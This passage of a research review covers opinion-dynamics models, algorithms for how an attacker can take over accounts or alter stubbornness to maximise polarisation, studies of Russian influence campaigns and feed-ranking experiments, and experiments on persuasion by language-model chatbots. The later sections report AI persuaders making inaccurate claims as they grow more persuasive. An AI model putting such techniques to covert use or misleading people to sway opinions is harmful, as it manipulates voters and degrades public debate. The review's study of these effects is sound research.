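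Chen and Rácz tested this on 548 Twitter users who had discussed an election in Delhi. Taking over 20 accounts could have moved the average by no more than 0.036. With accounts chosen by the greedy algorithm, disagreement rose from 0.48 to 2.12 and polarisation from 0.29 to 2.34. Despite this eightfold rise in polarisation, a typical user's distance from the average grew only from about 0.02 to 0.07. On a Reddit network of similar size, polarisation rose tenfold and the typical distance grew from about 0.01 to 0.04.

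Taking over the accounts closest to the average opinion was a simpler rule that often came close to the greedy algorithm. If the average is 0.5 and we ignore the influence between contacts, moving someone from 0.5 to 1 raises their squared distance from the average by 0.25. Moving someone from 0.9 to either extreme raises it by only 0.09, from 0.16 to 0.25. The attacker can pick these accounts without knowing the network's structure, but still has to choose the right extreme for each. When the extreme was chosen at random, the rule did poorly on Twitter. In a simulated network of two opposed communities, it reduced polarisation.

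An attacker could also divide people by changing their stubbornness. In *Wiser than the Wisest of Crowds* (Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis, 2024), an attacker who knew everyone's opinions made 50 people in a Twitter network discussing the war in Ukraine either completely stubborn or completely open to influence. This raised the crowd's error by up to 208%. The paper defines error as the mean squared distance between people's expressed opinions and the average inner opinion, so the increase mostly reflects a wider spread of opinions and doesn't mean that the average tripled.

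### Which networks are easiest to divide

Gaitonde and colleagues start with a population that agrees completely. Their attacker can change anyone's inner opinion, but the squares of all the changes can total at most a budget R². Suppose two people agree at 0.5 and the attacker moves their inner opinions to 0.2 and 0.8, which uses 0.18 of the budget. The result depends on the strength of the link between them.

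| Link weight | Expressed opinions | Disagreement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.025 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.44 and 0.56 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

If the link is weak, the two keep very different opinions, but the difference adds little to the measured disagreement between contacts, while a strong link pulls their opinions together until they barely differ. Disagreement is greatest at an intermediate link strength, where it equals R²/4. Gaitonde and colleagues proved that it can't exceed this value in any network.

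If the attacker wants to maximise the sum of disagreement and polarisation, the best it can achieve is

R² / (1 + λ₂),

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian, a matrix built from its links. This number is small when only a few links join two large parts of the network. Such networks are the easiest to divide, and the best attack pushes the two parts in opposite directions.

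By contrast, an attacker who wants to move everyone as far as possible from the original consensus does not need to know the network's structure. The best strategy is to shift everyone's inner opinion by the same amount, because averaging preserves a shared shift.

People may also form their opinions online but disagree with neighbours and colleagues they never meet there. Online averaging then does little to bring those neighbours' opinions closer, and the attacker can usually cause more disagreement than if the two networks were the same. But Gaitonde and colleagues found exceptions in which an online network that differed from the offline one reduced the attacker's power.

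They also studied a defender who makes some people's inner opinions harder to change, for example by teaching them to recognise fake news. In many versions of the problem, the defender can efficiently calculate how best to divide limited protection among people.

### Attackers who know only the network

Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, asked how well an attacker can do if they know the network's structure but nobody's opinions. The attacker changes k people's inner opinions to 1 to maximise disagreement or polarisation, rather than to raise the average opinion.

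The attacker pretends that everyone starts at 0 and picks the k people who would cause the most division if moved to 1. This works because only differences between opinions matter. If everyone really starts at 0.4, the differences are 60% as large and division is 36% as large for every possible choice, so the best choice stays the same. When people's starting opinions vary a little, the choice should still be a good one.

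Finding the best k people for increasing disagreement is NP-hard, as Chen and Rácz had suspected. Tu and colleagues gave an approximation algorithm that treats the problem as splitting the network into two groups of fixed sizes. It represents each person as a high-dimensional vector and separates the vectors with a random hyperplane. It then moves people across one at a time until one group has k members. The algorithm was too slow for large networks, so the researchers used greedy methods there.

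The table shows how much disagreement rose when the attacker changed 10% of people in the smallest network and 1% in the others.

| Network | People | Opinions known | Only network known | Most links | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, Delhi election | 548 | 447% | 465% | 106% | 216% |
| Twitter, US politics | 3,999 | 7.4% | 5.3% | −0.9% | −0.1% |
| Twitter, US politics | 21,999 | 86% | 84% | −2.4% | 22% |
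| Google+ | 22,999 | 713% | 712% | 1.5% | 50% |

The attacker who didn't know people's opinions sometimes did slightly better than the fully informed one, which also used a greedy method and may have missed the best choice. In the main tests, full information increased the effect on disagreement by a factor of at most 1.4 on any network. The gap for polarisation was slightly wider on the network of 3,999 people, at 27% with full information and 19% without. Choosing the people with the most links worked badly on the larger networks, probably because a hub affects so many people that their opinions tend to move together.

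The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It is a constant fraction of the best possible outcome, provided that the attacker can change a fixed share of the population, starting opinions don't vary much and some technical conditions hold. For an attacker who changes a tenth of the population, the guaranteed fraction is about half a percent.

The attacker still needs to know which side most people are on. In preliminary tests where the average inner opinion was 0.8 or more, Tu and colleagues found that their methods did much worse, since most people were already near the extreme the attacker was pushing towards. Two of their Twitter samples had averages of at least 0.85, so they reversed the scale for those samples before running the tests. Knowing individual opinions helped more when they varied widely, as they did in the network of 3,999 people.

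### When support is weaker than it looks

A source that wants to raise the average opinion risks instead relying on supporters who turn out to be lukewarm. In *Robust Opinion Maximization*, Theologis and colleagues choose each person's stubbornness to maximise the average in the worst case.

Suppose a source estimates three people's inner opinions at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, but any one of them may really be at 0. If it trusts its estimates, it should give all the influence to the first person, for an average of 0.9, but the average will be 0 if that is the person it has misjudged.

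The source can protect itself by spreading influence so that each person's contribution, their influence multiplied by their inner opinion, is the same.

| People relied on | Influence of each | Average if estimates are right | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first | 1, 0, 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| The first two | 0.47, 0.53, 0 | 0.847 | 0.424 |
| All three | 0.28, 0.31, 0.41 | 0.745 | 0.497 |

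With all three, each person contributes 0.248, so the source loses a third of the total whoever it has misjudged. The least supportive person gets the most influence because they need more of it to contribute as much as the others. If everyone had an influence of 1/3 instead, the worst case would be losing the first person's contribution of 0.3, which would leave 0.467.

In general, let ρ_i be the largest share by which the source may have overestimated person i's opinion, and let γ be the most that all these shares can add up to. In the example, every ρ_i is 1 and γ is 1. Theologis and colleagues proved that the best plan always takes one of two forms. Relying on person i alone guarantees

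s_i(1 − ρ_i),

and equalising the contributions of the k people with the highest estimated opinions guarantees

(k − γ) / (1/s_1 + … + 1/s_k).

The source calculates the first value for each person and the second for each k above γ, then picks the plan with the highest guarantee. If it were sure that it had overestimated the first person by no more than 40%, relying on that person alone would guarantee 0.54, and involving the others would no longer raise the guarantee.

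The source then has to find stubbornness values that produce the influence it wants. Theologis and colleagues proved that such values always exist if everyone can influence everyone else, directly or through others. If the three people give equal weight to one another, values of 0.75, 0.82 and 1 work. In a large network, though, everyone outside the chosen group would need a stubbornness of zero. A second version of the method therefore limits how much influence the source can redistribute.

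They tested the method on four real networks of 32,223 to about 1.3 million people. As the possible error grew, a plan that treated the estimates as exact quickly lost its advantage, and was sometimes worse than doing nothing. The robust plan held up much better. It spread influence over more people as the error grew, until the error was so large that relying on the single safest person was best. When errors were likely to affect whole communities together, it shifted influence towards people whose errors were more independent. On the largest network, the version with limited redistribution took seven to eight minutes on a laptop.

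The networks were real, but the researchers drew inner opinions at random, evenly between 0 and 1, so the source gives up little to protect itself against errors. In a network of 32,223 people, the 2,500 strongest supporters then all have opinions above 0.92. Even if errors could wipe out the support of 100 of them, equalising their contributions would guarantee an average of about 0.92. A source with only a few strong supporters would have to give up much more, as in the three-person example. The method also protects only against errors about inner opinions, and the source must still know every influence weight.

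### Estimating opinions and links

A source can see some of what people express, but most methods require their inner opinions. If it knows the influence weights, it can rearrange the averaging formula to work backwards:

s_i = (1 + d_i) z_i − Σ_j w_ij z_j,

where d_i is the sum of i's link weights. In the high street example, B expresses 0.35 and B's contacts express 0.275 and 0.575, so B's inner opinion is 3 × 0.35 − 0.85 = 0.2. But if the source misreads B's expressed opinion as 0.40, it calculates an inner opinion of 0.35. An error of 0.05 has become 0.15. For someone with 20 contacts it would become 1.05, more than the whole scale, so the inner opinions of well-connected people are the hardest to recover this way.

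Researchers themselves have sometimes relied on rough estimates of people's opinions. For the Delhi election network, Chen and Rácz used opinions that a language-processing program had inferred from tweets, and treated each user's latest recorded opinion as their inner one. For the US politics networks, Tu and colleagues estimated opinions from the political accounts that people followed. An attacker who can see whom people follow could make the same estimates, so hiding opinions offers limited protection if the lists of followed accounts stay public.

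The links are uncertain too. In the Reddit network, two people are linked if there are at least two other forums where both have posted, even if neither ever replied to the other. The sources also disagree about where that network's opinion data came from. Chen and Rácz describe the opinions as the sentiment of users' posts, but Tu and colleagues report that earlier researchers generated them from a power-law distribution. If so, the tenfold rise in polarisation on Reddit is weak evidence about real users. Neither team compared its estimates with what users said when asked, so their results don't show how large the errors are.

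One way to reduce the errors is to ask people what they think. Cinus, Miyauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model with Unknown Innate Opinions*, considered a planner who can learn the inner opinions of only a limited number of people and has to reconstruct the rest. They analysed how reconstruction errors affect the final result, and found that the planner could still reduce division effectively with quite limited information.

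In *Optimal interventions in opinion dynamics on large-scale, time-varying, random networks*, Cianfanelli, Como and colleagues (2025) study a planner who keeps adjusting people's inner opinions while the links between them form and disappear at random. The planner can't rely on any particular network, so the goal is to maximise the expected average opinion while opinions are still changing.

A planner can also learn from the results of its own actions. In *Online Minimization of Polarization and Disagreement via Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026), the planner starts without knowing anyone's inner opinions. After each intervention it observes a single number as feedback, and uses these numbers to choose better interventions over time. The goal is again to reduce division, but a source trying to increase division could learn about people's opinions in much the same way.

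## Measured effects of covert campaigns and feed ranking, 2012 to 2026

The models in the previous sections assume that a source can change some people's opinions, then calculate how far the change spreads. To find out whether this happens online, researchers have surveyed people who came across a covert campaign and run experiments that change what people see in their feeds. Most of the effects are small. The studies measure different outcomes, including voting, opinions on issues and feelings about political opponents.

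### Reminding 60 million people to vote

The largest experiment tested a message encouraging people to vote. On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook put the message at the top of about 60 million adult users' feeds, with a link to local polling places, an "I Voted" button and pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message. Facebook assigned users to these groups at random, so Bond, Fariss and colleagues could estimate both the message's direct effect and its effect through friends (*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, 2012).

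Seeing friends' pictures raised the share of people who clicked the button from 18% to 20%. But clicking told a person's friends that they had voted, so some people may have clicked for show. The researchers therefore matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with pictures than among those who saw no message. Without the pictures, the message had no measurable effect, although the data also fit an effect of up to about half a percentage point in either direction.

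Bond and colleagues measured the message's effect through friends by comparing the friends of people who got it with the friends of people who didn't. They counted the pairs of friends who interacted most on the site as close friends. The average user had 149 friends, about ten of them close. Each close friend who got the message raised a person's likelihood of voting by 0.224 percentage points, slightly more than would usually arise by chance. Messages to other friends had no detectable effect.

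The researchers estimated that the message produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends. These totals cover only users they could match to voting records, so the direct figure is well below 0.39% of 60 million.

The figure for friends is less certain than the direct one because it multiplies the effect of one close friend by the number of close friends, which also multiplies any error. It also implies that having one close friend get the message raised turnout more than half as much as getting it oneself, which is surprisingly strong. Bond and colleagues suggest that some of this influence happened face to face. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election and again found higher turnout, including among recipients' close friends.

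Neither experiment tested whether anyone changed their mind about a candidate. A platform could still affect an election by reminding only one side's supporters to vote, much as the high street campaign could gain C's signature without changing C's opinion.

### Who saw the Russian accounts

The Internet Research Agency, an organisation with close links to the Russian government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that the agency's posts appeared in the feeds of 32 million American Twitter users in the eight months before the 2016 presidential election. Most of those users had very few of the posts in their feeds.

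Eady and colleagues surveyed 1,496 Twitter users and collected the posts of every account those users followed. One percent of the users, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of all exposures to the Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. People who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many posts from the Russian accounts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most exposure came through ordinary users who had retweeted these accounts.

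In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The Russian accounts therefore supplied less than 3% of the posts in that feed from these three groups.

The researchers compared people's answers in April and October 2016 on eight issues, such as building a wall on the Mexican border. They found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions or in how far apart people thought the candidates were. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary). An effect within that limit could still matter. If opinions follow a bell curve and a group is evenly split, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations would raise support from 50% to 58%.

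Exposure also had no clear relationship with votes. The estimated change was 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him. Trump won Michigan by only about 0.2 points, but Eady and colleagues compare their results with his 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin, which they wrongly call his closest win. These results therefore don't rule out an effect large enough to decide a very close state, although Clinton would have needed several more states to win the election.

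*Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes* (Bail, Guay and colleagues, 2019) studied the effects of the agency's Twitter accounts in October and November 2017, using surveys of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Interacting with these accounts had no significant effect on any of the six outcomes measured, which included opinions on issues, feelings about the other party and the political accounts people followed.

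However, only 44 people in the main analysis first interacted with the accounts between the two surveys. A simple comparison of them with the other 1,106 has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it would miss most effects of a realistic size. Bail and colleagues also checked a longer period, from February 2016 to April 2018, in which 213 people had a first interaction. They again found no effect, but their only measure for that period was where people placed themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative.

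### Why committed partisans would barely move

The people most likely to interact with the Russian accounts in 2017 mostly followed accounts on their own political side, took a strong interest in politics and used Twitter often. Bail and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have failed to polarise people because it mostly interacted with those who were already polarised.

The message-count model of Nayak and colleagues, where a person's opinion is the source's share of the messages they have counted, makes the same prediction. Suppose a committed supporter has counted 45 messages from the source and 5 from its rival, for an opinion of 0.9. Ignoring fading, another 100 messages from the source raise that opinion to 0.967, a gain of 0.067. If the source instead sends one message each to 100 people who have counted one message from each side, each person moves from 0.5 to 0.667. The total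 gain is 16.7, about 250 times as large. A campaign that mostly reaches committed supporters can therefore have a huge number of exposures and almost no effect on the average opinion.

The null results fit this explanation but don't confirm it. Bail and colleagues found that the accounts had no substantially greater effect on people who were less interested in news, but with so few people they could easily have missed a difference. The campaign may also have failed simply because it was small. Among people who interacted with the Russian accounts, those interactions made up only 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

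If poor targeting was the problem, a campaign that reached undecided people could do better. The studies also covered only Twitter, so they don't measure the agency's effect on Facebook or Instagram, or the effect of hacked documents. They are even weaker evidence about AI-run campaigns, which can adapt to each person's replies. Neither study was an experiment, so people partly chose what they saw. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* points out this weakness. It also cites a working paper in which users whom the agency's bots had contacted changed how often they tweeted and the tone of their tweets, though this too was only a correlation.

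Eady and colleagues also suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have come from the belief that it had worked. News about Russian interference may have reduced trust in elections even among Americans who never saw a Russian post. Comparing exposed and unexposed users can't detect that loss of trust.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

A platform can reorder everyone's feed, so it has far more control over what people see than the agency had. During the 2020 US election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with independent academics to test several changes.

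In a three-month experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*) cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third for one group of participants. The cut had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including how extreme people's political views were and how they felt about the other party.

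Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). People spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but after three months their political attitudes had not detectably changed. Another experiment removed reshared posts from feeds, and Starnini and colleagues report that this also had no effect on polarised opinions.

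These experiments are good evidence that a large change in someone's feed need not change their opinions within a few months. But everyone in them had already been using a feed ranked by an algorithm. If the algorithm had affected their opinions years earlier, turning it off for three months might not undo the effect.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* by turning the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Working without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited 4,965 active American users and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks.

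About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. The table compares people who switched feeds with people who did not.

| Outcome | Change from turning the algorithm on | Change from turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Thinks the investigations into Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Dislikes Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
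| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points |

All the changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Across all questions about policy and current events, turning the algorithm on made opinions 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. In an evenly split population, that would raise support for the conservative position from 50% to about 55%. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other party.

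The algorithm showed people more posts from conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who had switched to it began following more conservative activists. On a chronological feed, they would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never switched. In the models' terms, the platform had changed people's links, and those changes remain when the algorithm is turned off.

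This could explain why turning an algorithm off had no effect on X, Facebook or Instagram. But the experiment didn't follow anyone who turned the algorithm on and then off again, so it doesn't directly show how long the change in opinion lasts. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also have been easier to influence for some other reason. The researchers couldn't adjust for personality, though the results held after they adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics.

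The effect also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the difference is real, the algorithm mostly moved people who were already open to conservative messages. It is also unclear from the experiment whether anyone at X intended the effect, since the algorithm also favoured entertainment and posts with many more likes.

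### Ranking out hostility

Other researchers have used browser extensions to rerank feeds without the platform's help. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The experiment, published in *Science* in 2025, changed the feeds of 1,256 participants for a week in the summer of 2024.

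The researchers moved these posts down in some people's feeds, so those people saw 91% fewer of them. These people then felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Other people saw 23% more of the posts and felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both results are statistically significant, but each effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to over 4 degrees. People also felt less angry and sad while using the feed with fewer of these posts, but this effect had disappeared when they were surveyed a day after the experiment ended. The researchers ran no later survey to check whether the warmer feelings lasted.

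Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, a browser extension either applied one of five new rankings to people's feeds or left their feeds unchanged. On average, the new rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. The two most effective rankings reduced polarisation by just over 0.04 standard deviations. One moved constructive posts up and insults and outrage down, and the other added posts from a range of reliable news sources.

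This effect was very small and only just statistically significant, in a study with ten main outcomes. All five rankings had effects in the same direction, though, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The full effect may be larger, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people still saw the usual feeds on their phones. The new rankings didn't detectably change support for political violence or knowledge of the news.

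### Are the effects really minimal?

Political scientists have long argued that campaigns have "minimal effects", because the people who pay attention to political messages already have firm views. Bail and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of field experiments in which campaign contact had an average effect of zero. The online results can be read as further evidence of minimal effects. Garcia (2023) wrote in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested* that the Meta experiments show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown* concludes that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

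Critics of this view argue that experiments on scattered individuals miss changes that spread through a network. The Friedkin-Johnsen model shows how this could happen. Suppose a new feed raises each user's inner opinion by 0.2. In the high street example, if only B uses it, B's expressed opinion rises by 0.1 and A's and C's by 0.05 each, so comparing B with the other two shows an effect of just 0.05. But if all three use it, everyone's expressed opinion rises by 0.2. In a real trial, participants rarely know one another, so the comparison group would hardly change. Contacts without the new feed would still limit the change in each participant's expressed opinion.

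Surveys may avoid part of this problem if people answer with their inner opinions, which in the model don't depend on their contacts. If a feed changes nobody's inner opinion, giving it to everyone won't change the average opinion, even though contacts influence each other.

A platform-wide change could have other effects, though, because it also changes what people post. Stray and colleagues expect journalists and politicians to write more constructive posts if the ranking rewards them, and people who have become less polarised to share less polarising content. Their experiment couldn't test either idea, because it changed the feeds of only a tiny share of each platform's users.

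*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would make a whole debate consistently less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on individuals' feelings about the other party. However, a debate can become less segregated without anyone changing their opinion.

The best direct evidence of spread is still the 2010 voting experiment, in which most of the estimated effect came through friends. But it measured turnout, and opinions may not spread the same way. The trials in villages and schools could detect some spread because they assigned whole communities to different treatments. Doing the same with feeds would probably require a platform's cooperation.

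Critics also say the experiments were too short. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers behind the X experiment works, suggests that opinions on current issues can change within weeks, while party loyalty may take much longer. Experiments in which people leave a platform give this some support. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, from 2020, leaving Facebook reduced support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

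There is no sign yet that the effects of reranking grow with time. Stray and colleagues' six-month experiment didn't find a clearly larger effect than Piccardi and colleagues' one-week experiment, although the two experiments used different rankings and measured feelings differently.

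## Sources built from language models, 2023 to 2026

A source that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write its own posts and answer anyone who replies, whereas a platform that reranks a feed only changes which posts people see.

Most of the earlier models assume that everyone gets the same message and that its effect depends only on who passes it on. A language model can write a different argument for each person and change its approach when someone objects. Language models also make it easy to hold an expressed opinion at 1, because an AI-run account can express the same view for as long as the source keeps it running.

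Cheap accounts help a source only if people listen to them. Suppose an account that always expresses 1 reaches all three residents in the high street example, and each gives it a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for their own inner opinion. Their average opinion rises from 0.4 to about 0.45. Ten such accounts raise it to 0.7 if each resident gives every account a weight of 0.1, but only to about 0.45 if each resident divides a total weight of 0.1 among the ten.

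### What one conversation can do

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. They involved 76,977 British adults and 19 language models, with the models arguing for set positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the initial effect remained.

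Replying to people increased persuasion much more than having information about them in advance. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Giving models personal information about participants, such as their existing views, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. The most effective instruction, to use facts and evidence, shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible.

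Training also made models more persuasive. Open models drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to persuade. This added 2.3 points and made one small model at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a source doesn't need the largest models.

Opinions of well-known candidates seem harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments on real elections that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Their support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100, and about a third of this effect remained a month later. Scientific American reports that Lin and colleagues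 also tested about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, where the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also had an effect of at least ten points.

The message-count model of Nayak and colleagues could explain the smaller effect in the presidential race, because people who have already heard a lot about a choice are harder to persuade. The experiments did not test this explanation. Nature Asia adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which few people would know in a covert campaign.

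### AI against skilled people

A 2023 meta-analysis found that AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, but got a different result with newer models. They ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants and did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how much the conversations changed political opinions compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

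| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | About 13 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The researchers paid them to prepare and offered cash prizes. In coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

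The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

### Persuasive claims and accurate ones

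A source that gains by making more claims has little reason to check them. In the 2025 experiments, 81% of the AI's claims were rated accurate in fact-checking. But when the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations overall, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

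The false claims were probably a by-product of saying more. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied.

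Vargiu and Nai report that Lin and colleagues' chatbots made more inaccurate claims when supporting right-leaning candidates than when supporting left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to stick to the facts.

### What remains months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about political issues. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Among those who replied, some persuasion lasted for months, but most of it disappeared.

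Getting people to act is a separate task from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), language models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition did not win the most signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue worked well for changing opinions, but produced fewer signatures than any of the seven other strategies.

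The researchers found no correlation between a version's effect on opinions and its effect on signing. They compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. But opinions also changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did, like C in the high street example.

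All these experiments measured one-to-one persuasion, and none tested whether participants went on to influence their friends. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, a lasting effect of 1.9 points is a rise of 0.019 in a person's inner opinion, far less than the shift assumed in the earlier algorithms, which move a seed to 1. If everyone has equal influence, a source would have to talk to more than half the population to raise the average by one point, or about a tenth of it if the source could pick people with five times the average influence. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect, but the experiments did not test this.

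### Thresholds among simulated people

To study how opinions spread, researchers have replaced people with language-model agents. Each agent receives information about what others think, and the model generates the agent's answer or next post.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, first tested a single agent. They asked it a yes-or-no question, told it its previous answer and the share of its ten peers who disagreed, then asked for a final answer. The chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve as disagreement increased. A little disagreement had hardly any effect, but beyond a certain point most answers flipped. In the voter model, and in the linear threshold model with random thresholds and equal weights, the chance of switching instead rises in proportion to the share of contacts who disagree.

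The level of peer disagreement needed to flip half of a model's answers depended on the model and the question. On questions about green energy, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash needed 62% to 93%, depending on the type of question and the starting answer, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini needed only about 40% to 50%. For both models, the first few peers a source wins over have almost no effect, but the next few may be decisive. The greedy algorithm therefore loses its 63% guarantee, as it does in complex contagion.

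The researchers then placed Gemini agents in ten networks of 100 agents each, with no source trying to steer them, and started 80% of the agents with one answer and 20% with the other. When most agents started with "no", every run ended with all of them answering "no", but when most started with "yes", several networks never reached agreement. One of these was a network in which every agent was in contact with every other, which would agree after one round in French's averaging model.

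The thresholds explain the difference. For the question they used, a "yes" flipped to "no" at 55% disagreement, but a "no" flipped to "yes" only at 95%. In the fully connected network, an agent in the minority sees about 81% of the others disagreeing, which is enough to flip a "yes" but not a "no". (The paper's discussion of this result says that "yes" answers are harder to flip, which contradicts its own table of thresholds for this question.)

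### Persuaders and relays

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) adds sources that try to persuade. It uses five small networks copied from Twitter, with 18 to 42 accounts each, and four language models. The most-followed account argues for a policy statement, and its belief stays fixed at 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In half of the 4,400 runs, a second persuader argues against the statement, with its belief fixed at 0. The other agents read their feeds and can post, comment or share. After each of ten rounds, they answer a seven-point question, and the probabilities the model gives to the seven options are combined into a belief on the same scale.

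With one persuader, belief rose by at least 0.1 in 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks, and in 22% to 52% of agents in the densest. With two persuaders, average beliefs ended close to the answer the same language model gives with no network, feed or persona. That answer resembles an inner opinion in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, but it comes from the language model, not from the starting beliefs the researchers gave the agents. The results of a simulated contest between two campaigns may therefore reflect the language model's training more than the campaigns.

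In the runs with two persuaders, each post an agent saw directly from a persuader was associated with a shift of about 0.003 to 0.007 towards that persuader's position. Over ten rounds this added up to between 0.16 and 0.32. Posts that arrived through another agent usually had a much weaker association, although for one model, relays of the opposing persuader's message had about as strong an association as the original posts. These are correlations, because exposure was not randomised.

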